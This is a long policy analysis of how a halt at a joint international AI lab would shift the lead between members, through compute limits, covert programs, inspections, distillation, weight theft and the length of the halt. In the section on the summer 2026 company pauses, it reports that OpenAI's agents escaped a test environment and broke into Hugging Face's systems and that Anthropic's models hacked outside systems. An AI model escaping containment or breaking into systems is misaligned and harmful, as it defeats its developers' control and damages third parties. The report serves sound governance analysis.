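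MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. According to Scher and colleagues, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, so under the limit a Chinese program could not do a larger training run than China already has. They still list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. A lead is worth less when nobody is allowed to build on it and other countries have time to learn.

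Forethought's limit for the Intelsat-style lab, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times higher. To exceed it, a member needs the lab's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the new model isn't gaining the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. Below the limit, the plan requires neither, and it has no stricter rule during a halt. A trailing member could therefore spend an entire halt training models of up to 10^27 FLOP.

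The limit leaves national programs a lot of room. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, half a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed at least five data centers with more compute than half a million H100s, the largest with nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A near rival with one such site could reach the limit during a six-month halt, but a country without one, such as New Zealand, could not.

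The effect on the leader also depends on whether the limit is on capability or compute. A capability limit forces the leader to wait. If the limit is instead on the compute used in each training run, the leader can keep improving its algorithms and data, and so make better models with runs of the same size. It can also run many more experiments than the follower, because its total compute isn't limited. A leader with five times the compute would keep some of its research advantage, but it could no longer train a bigger model than its rival.

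### The same objection to Plan A

The clearest argument about lawful catch-up concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. The scenario has no joint lab; American and Chinese companies keep training their own models, but in data centers that both governments inspect and under a shared capability ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate.

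The plan takes effect around 2030. The two governments let capabilities rise in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, once AIs are about as good as the best human experts. Accounts of the pause's length vary. Semafor, a news outlet, describes a couple of years. Astral Codex Ten gives roughly ten, although the scenario itself moves on to superintelligence in 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had found a way to make more capable systems safe. By any of these accounts, a country a year behind has time to reach the same level before the pause ends.

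A reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement argued that if the world agreed today to build nothing more powerful than Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China would presumably still develop its own Mythos, even if it could go no further. Companies would have to publish their research, so nobody could build up a new lead. If the deal then collapsed, the US would have "burned our entire lead", in the reader's words, and dozens of labs would be within reach of superintelligence instead of one or two.

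The authors deny this in their reply, but on different grounds. They argue that a secret program would be very slow and that by 2040 better technology would have ruled one out. Neither point applies to a country that catches up openly while staying below the ceiling. Kokotajlo accepts that kind of catching up. He tells the podcast that one of the plan's four principles is to "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier", because he thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be terrible. China's consent also depends on this. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race and would therefore benefit from "an enforced tie".

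The plan's supporters and this critic agree that a shared ceiling narrows the gap, but disagree about whether that is a loss. This matters for a joint lab because a trailing member might refuse to join, or to stop its own program, without some room to advance. The leading member would then give up part of its lead to get the halt. It may consider this worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe, but it should understand the trade-off before it signs.

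### Why a fixed compute limit gets looser

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues write that capability at a given training scale rises rapidly, and that a model trained at their limit when the agreement takes effect could be much more capable than one trained at that limit today. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

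Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its level each year. After three years, a 10^27 FLOP run would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP today. To keep the ceiling where it started, the lab would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Even MIRI's limit would allow the equivalent of today's 10^27 run after a little more than six years. A fixed limit therefore would not work for a long halt. Over a six-month halt, though, the ceiling would rise by a factor of only 1.7 in equivalent compute, so a fixed limit would work reasonably well.

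Forethought anticipates this, and its plan lets the lab change the threshold as algorithms improve. The threshold isn't on the plan's list of major decisions, so the US could presumably change it alone. The US could then halt the lab and, on the same day, lower the threshold far enough that the followers would have to stop too. Enforcement is on the list, though, so the followers could resist at that stage.

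Plan A instead aims to slow algorithmic progress by requiring companies to publish their research. According to the paper, companies would then invest less in making discoveries, because rivals could copy them at once. The goal is for AI to progress mainly through additional chips, because inspectors can count them.

One reader on LessWrong doubts that officials could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines a regulator with 200 staff hearing that a foreign model seems oddly smarter since a recent paper. By the time the regulator has made inquiries, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The countries most willing to skirt the rules would gain an advantage. Another reader expects researchers to keep their best ideas private until the pause lifts and then use them all at once. This second worry is more serious for a halted joint lab. Publication would leave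 the members equally well informed, but a trailing member that saved up its discoveries would look inactive until the halt ended.

### If one member continues in secret

If everyone else has stopped, all of the secret program's progress changes the gap. But the program can use only the chips it can hide, which slows it a great deal. For example, a follower six months behind might be able to catch up in six months through its own research alone if it used all of its compute. If it can hide only 1.5% of that compute, its research speed falls to about 12% under Gan's square-root assumption, and catching up takes about four years. The leader could cheat too. If it had five times as many chips as the follower and hid the same percentage, it would have five times as much hidden compute and would pull further ahead.

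In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert Chinese program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. A reader asked why such a program would need more than ten years to do the last year of work before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the covert program would have very little.

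The square-root assumption gives a similar answer. With 0.5% of the world's research compute, the covert program would work at about 7% of the speed of all other researchers together, so it would take about 14 years to do what they do in one. If the leading project had only a fifth of the research compute, the covert program would work at 16% of that project's speed and take a little over six years to match a year of its work. Copying published algorithms would shorten this further, and the authors acknowledge that such ideas would leak. But the chips might not last that long. One reader thinks most of them break after about five years, and replacing them would mean more smuggling.

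A program of this size is therefore a minor threat if a joint lab halts for some months. The threat would become serious if the halt lasted for years, or if inspectors missed much more than 1 or 2% of the chips.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors must establish that the data centers a country declares are doing what the country says, and that it has no others. A large undeclared site would be hard to hide because advanced AI needs so many chips and so much electricity to run them. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center.

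Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly different estimate, that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by combining what they know about the biggest sites with the sales records of chip designers and factories. Both figures come from people who support the plan, and no inspector has tested either. The monitoring technology would also take another year or two to develop. If a joint lab had to halt before then, the members would depend on people with physical access to each other's data centers. Scher and colleagues would also begin this way.

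The strongest doubts are about hidden research, which nobody can count. Inspectors could tell that a hall of chips exists, and probably whether it is training a large new model or answering customers' questions. They would find it much harder to tell whether a small experiment on permitted chips was also useful for forbidden work. One reader of the plan points out that it aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute has been verified, but offers no comparable figure for research that a cheating country conceals inside activity the inspectors are already watching. According to the same reader, the plan concedes in a footnote that such concealment is possible.

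Better algorithms also make the missing 1 or 2% more dangerous every year. Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements of this kind become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, since a few hidden machines would then be enough. A reader also argues that in a contest between two countries, each gains power from having an AI somewhat better than the agreement allows, even if they set a lower limit. Fear of AI therefore makes countries want a low limit without giving them a reason to comply with it.

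Somebody also has to interpret the evidence. If chip sales records and the on-site count differ by 10,000 chips, the gap may be a clerical error or the start of a secret program. A trailing member under suspicion would have a strong incentive to call it an error and prolong the argument, because an inquiry that takes four months is useless if the halt lasts only three.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

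In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. By then the US had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspections. It covered only explosions, so the laboratories kept designing weapons.

During the moratorium, American scientists worked partly on weapon safety. At Los Alamos they ran experiments with too little nuclear material for a real nuclear explosion. According to the laboratory's own later account, these revealed safety problems in some existing weapons. Designers could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed. Meanwhile, the political commitment to the moratorium weakened. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the US free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had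 never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing first. In July 1961 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that tests would start again that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the most important of them, objected that this would mainly help the Americans improve their own weapons. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and tested on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the most powerful man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The US responded with an underground test on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had.

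President Kennedy explained the delay in a televised address that March. He said a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place. He judged that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains but had not overturned America's overall military strength. He feared what another Soviet series might achieve if the US did not test as well. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

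The Soviet Union, which had run fewer tests than the US, gained its advantage mostly by being ready when the halt ended. A national AI program could prepare in the same way by collecting data, writing training code and planning experiments without training anything above the limit. It could then start training as soon as the rules allowed it or it decided to break them. The US learned of the Soviet tests almost immediately because large explosions in the atmosphere are impossible to hide, but a training run gives no such obvious sign.

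## What knowledge and model weights leave the lab

A national program that keeps working during a halt can learn from what the joint lab discovered before it stopped. That knowledge can reach the program through returning staff, shared results and code, answers from the lab's models, theft, and the inspectors who check the halt. The evidence on these routes is uneven. American and Chinese developers openly dispute copying, and most figures on copying come from people with a stake in the dispute. The one well-known case of designs leaving a jointly owned enterprise comes from uranium enrichment.

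### What a halted lab still has to teach

The stock is everything the lab knows that a follower has not yet absorbed, and the flow is what the lab adds to it each month. A halt stops the flow but does not itself reduce the stock.

Suppose the lab makes ten useful discoveries a month, and a follower that does no research of its own absorbs a sixth of its backlog each month. With a backlog of 60, it absorbs ten while the lab adds ten, so it stays six months behind. Once the lab halts, the backlog falls to 50 after one month and to 20 after six. The follower has learned 40 things in half a year in which the lab discovered nothing. (The diffusion term *δ* in Gan's equations describes the same process.)

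Gan keeps this rate constant, but a halt could raise or lower it. If the trailing member's best engineers come home from the lab and raise the rate to a third, the backlog falls to five discoveries after six months. If the lab locks its files on the day of the halt and the rate drops to a twelfth, 36 remain.

A lab that learns of a discovery still has to get it working on its own systems. A training method that works on one cluster may fail on different chips or at another scale, so engineers have to run experiments until they find settings that work. They need compute for these experiments and enough experience to see why one failed. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that export controls had pushed Chinese labs to work with Chinese chipmakers on fitting hardware and software together. He also said that Alibaba planned to invest a little over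 $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The leading member learns from the lab too, and it has more chips and engineers to learn with. Suppose its national program is six months behind the lab and the trailing member's is twelve. If the leading member closes a third of its remaining gap with the lab each month and the trailing member closes a twelfth, the gap between the two members grows from six months to about seven and a half by the third month. It falls below six only in the eighth month, when the leading member has almost caught up with the lab. The example leaves out both members' own research, but it shows that an open archive doesn't automatically favor the member that is behind.

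### Staff who go home

Researchers take home knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which ideas failed, how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, and which of a hundred settings matter. This knowledge is probably the hardest to keep in the lab, because searching researchers as they leave can't detect it.

A halt would speed up the transfer of knowledge from the joint lab to national programs. Researchers who build more capable models would have little to do, and their governments would have good reasons to recall them. Their knowledge would also stay current until the lab restarted, whereas researchers who leave a running lab fall a little further behind the frontier every month. A rule that makes departing staff wait six months before joining a national program would still delay the transfer, but their knowledge would be just as current at the end of the wait.

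There is little evidence of how much staff take with them when they move between today's developers. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes meeting three senior Moonshot engineers in Beijing in April 2026. Two had studied at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, but Colville warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single one-hour meeting. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Both observations support the view that China has people who could absorb a great deal, but neither shows what anyone brought back to China.

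### The centrifuge designs Khan took from Urenco

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together, and they founded Urenco to do it. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the rare form that power stations and bombs need. The technology was secret because a plant that makes fuel can also make material for weapons.

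Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo, helping translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. After India exploded its first nuclear device that May, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. At the end of 1975 he went home with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

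Pakistan gave Khan his own laboratory in 1976. By his own account, it first enriched a little uranium in 1978. Estimates of when Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb cluster around the mid-1980s, about ten years after he left the Netherlands. During those years, his engineers had to make rotors from special steel, buy components from European companies willing to sell them, and learn to keep thousands of centrifuges spinning without breaking. The list of suppliers may have been as useful to them as the drawings.

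Ten years is a poor forecast for AI, though. Pakistan had no enrichment industry when Khan returned, so it resembled a distant partner that receives the lab's code but has few chips to run it on. A near rival already has data centers and experienced teams, so it would be more like a country that already ran centrifuges and could use a better design much sooner. The case applies more directly to the lab's security. Three governments ran Urenco, and the designs reached Pakistan, which wasn't a member, through a subcontractor in one of the three countries.

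### Results and code that members may see

Members of a joint lab would have lawful access to some of its research, and possibly to its training code. Code helps a trailing state more than a paper, because it contains details a paper leaves out. A trailing state with the code, the training data and enough compute could repeat the lab's last training run.

In Forethought's plan, the lab owns all the results, and transferring the rights to a private company takes two-thirds of the votes. This rule controls who may sell the results, but it can't stop engineers from learning from them or from using the same ideas in their own country in a form that nobody could trace. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of companies that could do the work under contract. If they did, much of the detailed knowledge would stay with companies that already work in the leading member,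 which has the least need to bring knowledge home.

During a halt, members would have time to study the lab's earlier results. Some new results would still help them, because safety research can explain how models work internally, and developers can use that knowledge to improve their models. The lab could close its archive when the halt begins, but it couldn't recall the copies that members had already made.

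### Learning from the lab's models

In distillation, a follower asks a better model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no access to the lab's files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fake accounts, according to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Anthropic has since also accused Z.ai and Alibaba, according to Fortune (2026).

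These counts are measurements, but they come from the records of Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They also don't measure how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, they would total 17 billion tokens. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion, so Claude's answers would be less than 0.2% of the training data. Their influence is probably larger than that fraction suggests, because developers use such answers mainly in the last stages of training, when a small amount of good material can change a model a lot.

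Companies that copy models seem to value new ones most. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A halted lab would release no new models to copy, but its last model would stay in use, and the follower would have months to query it instead of the weeks before a successor appears. The fake accounts helped expose the Chinese developers. A member of a joint lab could query the model through ordinary government and company accounts, and the lab would struggle to tell distillation from heavy use.

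A trailing member could also use the joint lab's best model to speed up its own AI research throughout a halt. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter export controls, claims that Chinese developers use American models this way. Doing so would require no leak, and it would break no rule unless the members had agreed to forbid it.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from copying

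The fullest public argument about how much a follower depends on a leader concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the top technology official at the White House, said the US had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

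Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The ministry said that the US had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies distill Chinese models. It also said the US had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. A short interval is weak evidence that the Chinese models were developed independently, because a company that copied quickly would also release its model soon after the leader.

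Outside researchers were skeptical of the American account too. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence and that some praised K3's technical innovations. *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, an Italian article in Punto Informatico, quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research nonprofit, on the timing. Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and he argues that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in about two weeks.

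This is a good argument against Fable as the main source of K3's abilities, but it may understate the time available. According to The Standard, the US government withdrew Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some customers must have used it before July. A few extra weeks would still be very little time for a model of K3's size, though they might be enough to add some of Fable's answers to the training data at the end of training.

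Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested K3 and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, The Insider reports. Colville adds that the test pointed to data from an older Claude model, not Fable. This is the best independent evidence in the dispute, because anybody with access to K3 can repeat the test. It shows that Claude's outputs were in the training data but not how they got there, since anyone can find collections of Claude's answers on the public site Hugging Face, some of them advertised for distillation. It also doesn't show how much worse K3 would have been without Claude's outputs.

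Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, an American AI research institute, thinks a follower's models would not be much worse without distillation. In Punto Informatico's account, he argues that distillation passes on mostly a model's style, which would explain why a distilled model may claim to be Claude. He attributes more advanced abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. He says doing this through a competitor's paid service would be too slow and expensive, and that if copying were enough, everyone would have a K3. His point about speed would be weaker during a halt, because a follower would have more time, but it would still have to pay for the queries and the compute.

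Chan took a similar position before K3 existed. He told Congress that distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, because they can improve a model only to a limited extent. As evidence of original work, he cited published methods, including a DeepSeek technique for processing long texts with less computation, which Z.ai then adopted. Followers therefore also learn from each other, and a halt at the leader wouldn't stop that. Even the US State Department warned, in an April cable that Reuters saw, that distilled models seem to match the original on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance".

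Attempts to estimate the copied share have made little progress. *America First*, a newsletter post written soon after K3's release, cites a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech but says it is unclear how confident he would be in it. The post speculates that if Chinese progress really depends on American models, the US could slow both countries by slowing its own companies. It suggests measuring what proportion of each new foreign model depends on the public abilities of American ones, which nobody has yet done.

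Anthropic's policy paper estimates that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with at least several months now, by stopping both the copying of its models through distillation and China's access to restricted chips. This is a guess by a company that would profit from both measures, and it doesn't separate the effect of less copying from that of fewer chips.

Distillation is only one kind of diffusion, so the dispute can't settle whether diffusion supplies 80% of a follower's progress, as in Gan's central case. The evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers would slow down if American progress stopped, but very unlikely that they would stop too. The article in Punto Informatico comes to the same conclusion.

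### Stolen weights

With enough chips, a thief who copies the lab's weights can run its best model the same day, without absorbing any of the lab's knowledge. This closes the gap in usable models.

Running one copy takes few chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes and fit in the memory of 35 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so under their rules the thief would need a small hidden cluster. Running enough copies for a whole army or research program would take thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

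The weights don't contain the training data, the training code or the record of failed attempts, so a member that steals only the weights can run the model but lacks the means to make its successor. Stand-alone capability includes what a member could train as well as what it could run, so the theft hardly raises it at first. If the lab later restarts, the thief will fall behind again unless its own researchers have improved in the meantime.

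A country that stole a model would probably get better at building its own, because it could question the stolen model without limits, study how it works inside and train it further. It could also use the model to do research. If the country were twelve months behind in its ability to build models, and the stolen model doubled the speed of its researchers, it could do that twelve months of work in six. The better AI gets at AI research, the sooner a country that stole the best model but couldn't have built it will be able to build the next one.

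A halt makes slow theft of model weights more rewarding. Copying 2.8 terabytes out of the lab takes a little over six hours at a billion bits a second, but about eight and a half months if the lab limits outgoing traffic to a million bits a second. A follower six to eight months behind a running lab would gain almost nothing from the slower copy, because by the time it finished, the follower could build an equally good model itself. If the lab had halted, the copy would still be the newest model there is.

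### Protecting the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND grades defenses by the strongest attacker they can stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 is meant to stop those states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

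A near rival that wanted a joint lab's weights would be an attacker of the last kind. No developer has publicly claimed to meet level 5. The security standard Anthropic introduced in May 2025 for its strongest models aims to stop most attackers, but not states that target the company specifically. If a joint lab used the same defenses as today's companies, its members would have to assume that a determined near rival could steal the weights.

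Forethought's draft treaty sets a stricter standard, defining a secure model as one that nobody could steal even with a state-level cyberattack, which is close to level 5. Forethought expects an international project to be more secure than private companies, because governments would be involved, but possibly less secure than a US-only project, because more parties would take part.

Splitting the key to the encrypted weights among the founding members would help prevent theft from storage, since a thief would need the pieces held by six founders. It would help less while a model is running, because its weights are then readable. Forethought designed the split mainly to prevent the US from taking the model for itself, and it directs the rest of its security at countries outside the project. But a trailing member that hosts one of the lab's data centers would have its own guards and technicians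 working next to the chips.

A halt could make the risk of theft easier to manage. The lab would need its newest, unfinished model only for safety research, so it could encrypt that model, split the key and keep only older models in use. A thief could then steal nothing better than the models members already used every day. But safety researchers would lose easy access to the model they most need to study, and the lab would have to decide whether the protection was worth slowing their research.

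### What inspectors learn, and how open research should be

Information can leak through inspections, a route that hardly exists until the halt begins. To confirm that nobody is training models, inspectors have to see data centers that their owners would otherwise keep closed. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

Someone who only counts chips learns little about how to train a model, though the number and layout of the chips, the network between them and the cooling could help a rival build a better data center. Checks on research reveal more, because an interviewer has to know enough about AI to recognize a forbidden experiment, and a person who knows that much can also learn from hearing about it. Scher and colleagues expect fewer inspections to be needed as monitoring devices on the chips improve. That should reduce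 what inspectors learn in the data center, but the devices can't replace the interviews.

Political scientists have long recognized this problem in arms control. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's own model includes only the resources used for monitoring, not this security risk, so it understates the drawbacks of a closely monitored halt for a leading member with secrets to lose.

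The AI Futures Project's Plan A accepts this drawback and has companies publish their research, which makes it harder to hide forbidden work but also gives the follower much of the knowledge it lacks. In principle, the members could verify a halt without sharing most of that knowledge. They need to know what researchers are doing now, while the leader's advantage lies mostly in what it learned before the halt. A rule could require each national program to disclose every new experiment but let it keep its older results secret.

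In practice, it is hard to tell methods developed before a halt from those developed during it. Suppose a follower's inspectors find that the leader's existing models have started to solve problems they used to fail, and the leader says its engineers have applied a method from before the halt. To check this, the inspectors would have to see the method, and might need to see several others to judge whether it was really old. The leader would give away part of its lead by opening its archive, but if it refuses, the follower has to take its word and may decide to resume its own work.

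## How the length of a halt changes who gains

A trailing state needs time to use whatever reaches it from the lab. A two-week halt hardly helps it, a year may be enough for it to catch up, and after several years the chips everyone has bought during the halt can matter more than the original lead. The evidence comes from Gan's model, pauses by two AI companies in the summer of 2026, and a fifteen-year break in battleship building between the world wars.

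### From two weeks to five years

The halts that people have made or proposed range from two weeks to possibly decades. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Forethought wants its Intelsat-style lab to be able to pause "for a few months at a time" while AI is improving very fast. In a separate note, Forethought suggests that the US stop frontier development for one month when that period begins, and use the month to negotiate treaties. Elon Musk and others signed a 2023 open letter requesting a six-month pause, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. In Plan A, as Gan describes it, the US and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor a worldwide halt that ends only when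 researchers have good reason to think it safe to continue, which they say could take decades.

The table applies Gan's constant-speed equations to halts of these lengths. The third column uses his central case, a follower six months behind that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. In the last column, the follower starts at the same speed but does all its own research and never slows. Both columns assume the worst case for the leader, in which it stands still while the follower works at full speed.

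| Length of halt | Example | Lead lost, follower mostly copying | Lead lost, follower doing all its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's partial pause, 2026 | 7% | 8% |
| 1 month | Pause for a treaty convention | 16% | 17% |
| 3 months | "A few months at a time" | 41% | 50% |
| 6 months | 2023 open letter | 69% | 100% |
| 12 months | None of the above | 100% | 100%, since month 6 |
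| 5 years | Plan A | 100%, since month 12 | 100%, since month 6 |

In a halt of a month or less, the two followers gain almost the same amount. Members of a joint lab could therefore agree on a short halt without settling how much the trailing member copies. They would only need to know the raw lead, because the share of the lead that is lost is roughly the length of the halt divided by the lead. With a catch-up time of twelve months, a leader that is four months ahead loses 22% of its lead in a one-month halt, and a leader that is eight months ahead loses 12%. The dispute over copying starts to matter when a halt lasts around three months.

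If the US is six months ahead, a one-month pause would leave it about five months ahead even if China ignored the pause completely. Politicians often talk as if a pause of any length would be fatal. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is much stronger against a year-long pause than a one-month one.

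Forethought says a month-long pause is acceptable if the US is well over a month ahead, but might be too long if the lead is only a few months. Under its proposal, the US would promise the pause in advance, and a panel of experts would decide when it starts. Other countries could send delegates to the talks if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights, so a follower that kept working would lose its seat. Forethought's summary of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

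The proposal's weakness is that the convention could be extended, which Forethought counts as an advantage. If the follower depends mostly on diffusion, each month of a halt closes less of the gap than the month before. The first month closes 16% of the original gap, the second 14%, the third 12% and the twelfth under 4%. A leader that decides month by month would never lose much of its lead in a single extension, but it would have no lead left after a year. A trailing member that wanted to catch up would therefore do better to request several one-month extensions than a year-long halt at the start.

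### The company pauses of summer 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's pause. In July, the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might cross its highest threshold for dangerous cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it spent the two-week pause strengthening isolation, network controls and monitoring. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter rules, while OpenAI held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted its large frontier run on 28 August.

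Anthropic's models had also hacked outside systems. At the end of August, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Center for American Progress notes that both companies largely restarted training after strengthening their safeguards and that neither adopted a formal pause.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests that the pause could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules. Twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra's release could slip. These are expectations about release dates, so they don't show whether, or how far, any competitor advanced.

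A measurement would probably miss the effect anyway. Even a complete two-week halt would shorten a six-month lead by only 7%, and the error on a single model's score can correspond to several months of progress. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, paused some of its own that summer. The episode is better evidence that developers can stop risky work for a few weeks and restart it than evidence about whether rivals can catch up during a halt.

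### When short halts add up

A joint lab that may stop for a few months at a time will probably stop more than once. How much of its lead it loses overall depends on how fast it pulls ahead again between halts.

Suppose the lab halts for three months, trains for three months at its old speed, and halts for another three. If the follower relies mostly on diffusion, the first halt leaves 59% of the original gap. When the lab restarts, the follower has less to copy and moves more slowly than the lab, so the gap widens to 72%. The second halt cuts it to 40%. A single six-month halt would have left 31%.

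While the lab is running, the gap *G* follows

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ − (*G*₀ − *G*₁) e^(−*δt*)

where *G*₀ is the original gap, *G*₁ the gap at the restart, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 13% here. The lab regains half of what a halt cost it in 5.2 months, half of the remainder in the next 5.2, and so on. If it alternated three-month halts with three months of training indefinitely, its lead would settle into a cycle between about 50% and 25% of the original. The follower would never draw level, but the lab would start every later halt with at most half of its original lead.

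A follower that does all its own research moves as fast as the lab whenever the lab is running, so it keeps whatever it gains during a halt. Two three-month halts therefore erase a six-month lead, whether they come three months or three years apart. Members facing such a follower should count the total months the lab has been halted, because each halt on its own will look harmless.

The lab may also need time to restart after a halt, especially if researchers have gone home. If it needs a month to reassemble its teams and restart its training runs, a three-month halt delays its work by four months and erases 52% of the lead instead of 41%. This extra delay recurs with every halt.

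### Chips that accumulate while everyone waits

The discussion so far has assumed that the follower keeps working while the leader stops. If every member complies, the capability gap stays the same, but a longer halt is riskier for the leader because members keep buying chips. A follower that breaks out of the agreement after two years would have the same capability as when the halt began, but far more compute.

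In Gan's calibration, where research capacity doubles every year, a follower that breaks out at the start of the halt needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader. If it breaks out after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. The constant-speed formula gives similar results, with catch-up time falling from 12 months to 8.2 if the follower's own research is twice as fast, and to 5.1 if it is four times as fast. Catching up speeds up less than the research does because the follower gets most of its early progress from diffusion, which doesn't depend on its chips in this model.

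A follower that does more of its own research benefits more from new chips:

| Diffusion's share of progress at the start | Own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time from day one (months) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

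The follower in the second row is probably more like a near rival that has mobilized for a breakout. After two years, it would catch up in under three months. A joint lab could easily take that long to respond if its members first had to meet, argue and vote on restarting.

Inspections that are fast enough at the start of a halt may be too slow later. Gan gives the example of a follower that starts to advance secretly in month 12 of a two-year halt and is discovered ten months later. Ten months would have been fast enough on the first day, when catching up took 12 months. By month 12, catching up takes only 8.61 months, so the follower has already overtaken the leader when inspectors find out. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the halt goes on, scheduling an earlier restart or adding other safeguards.

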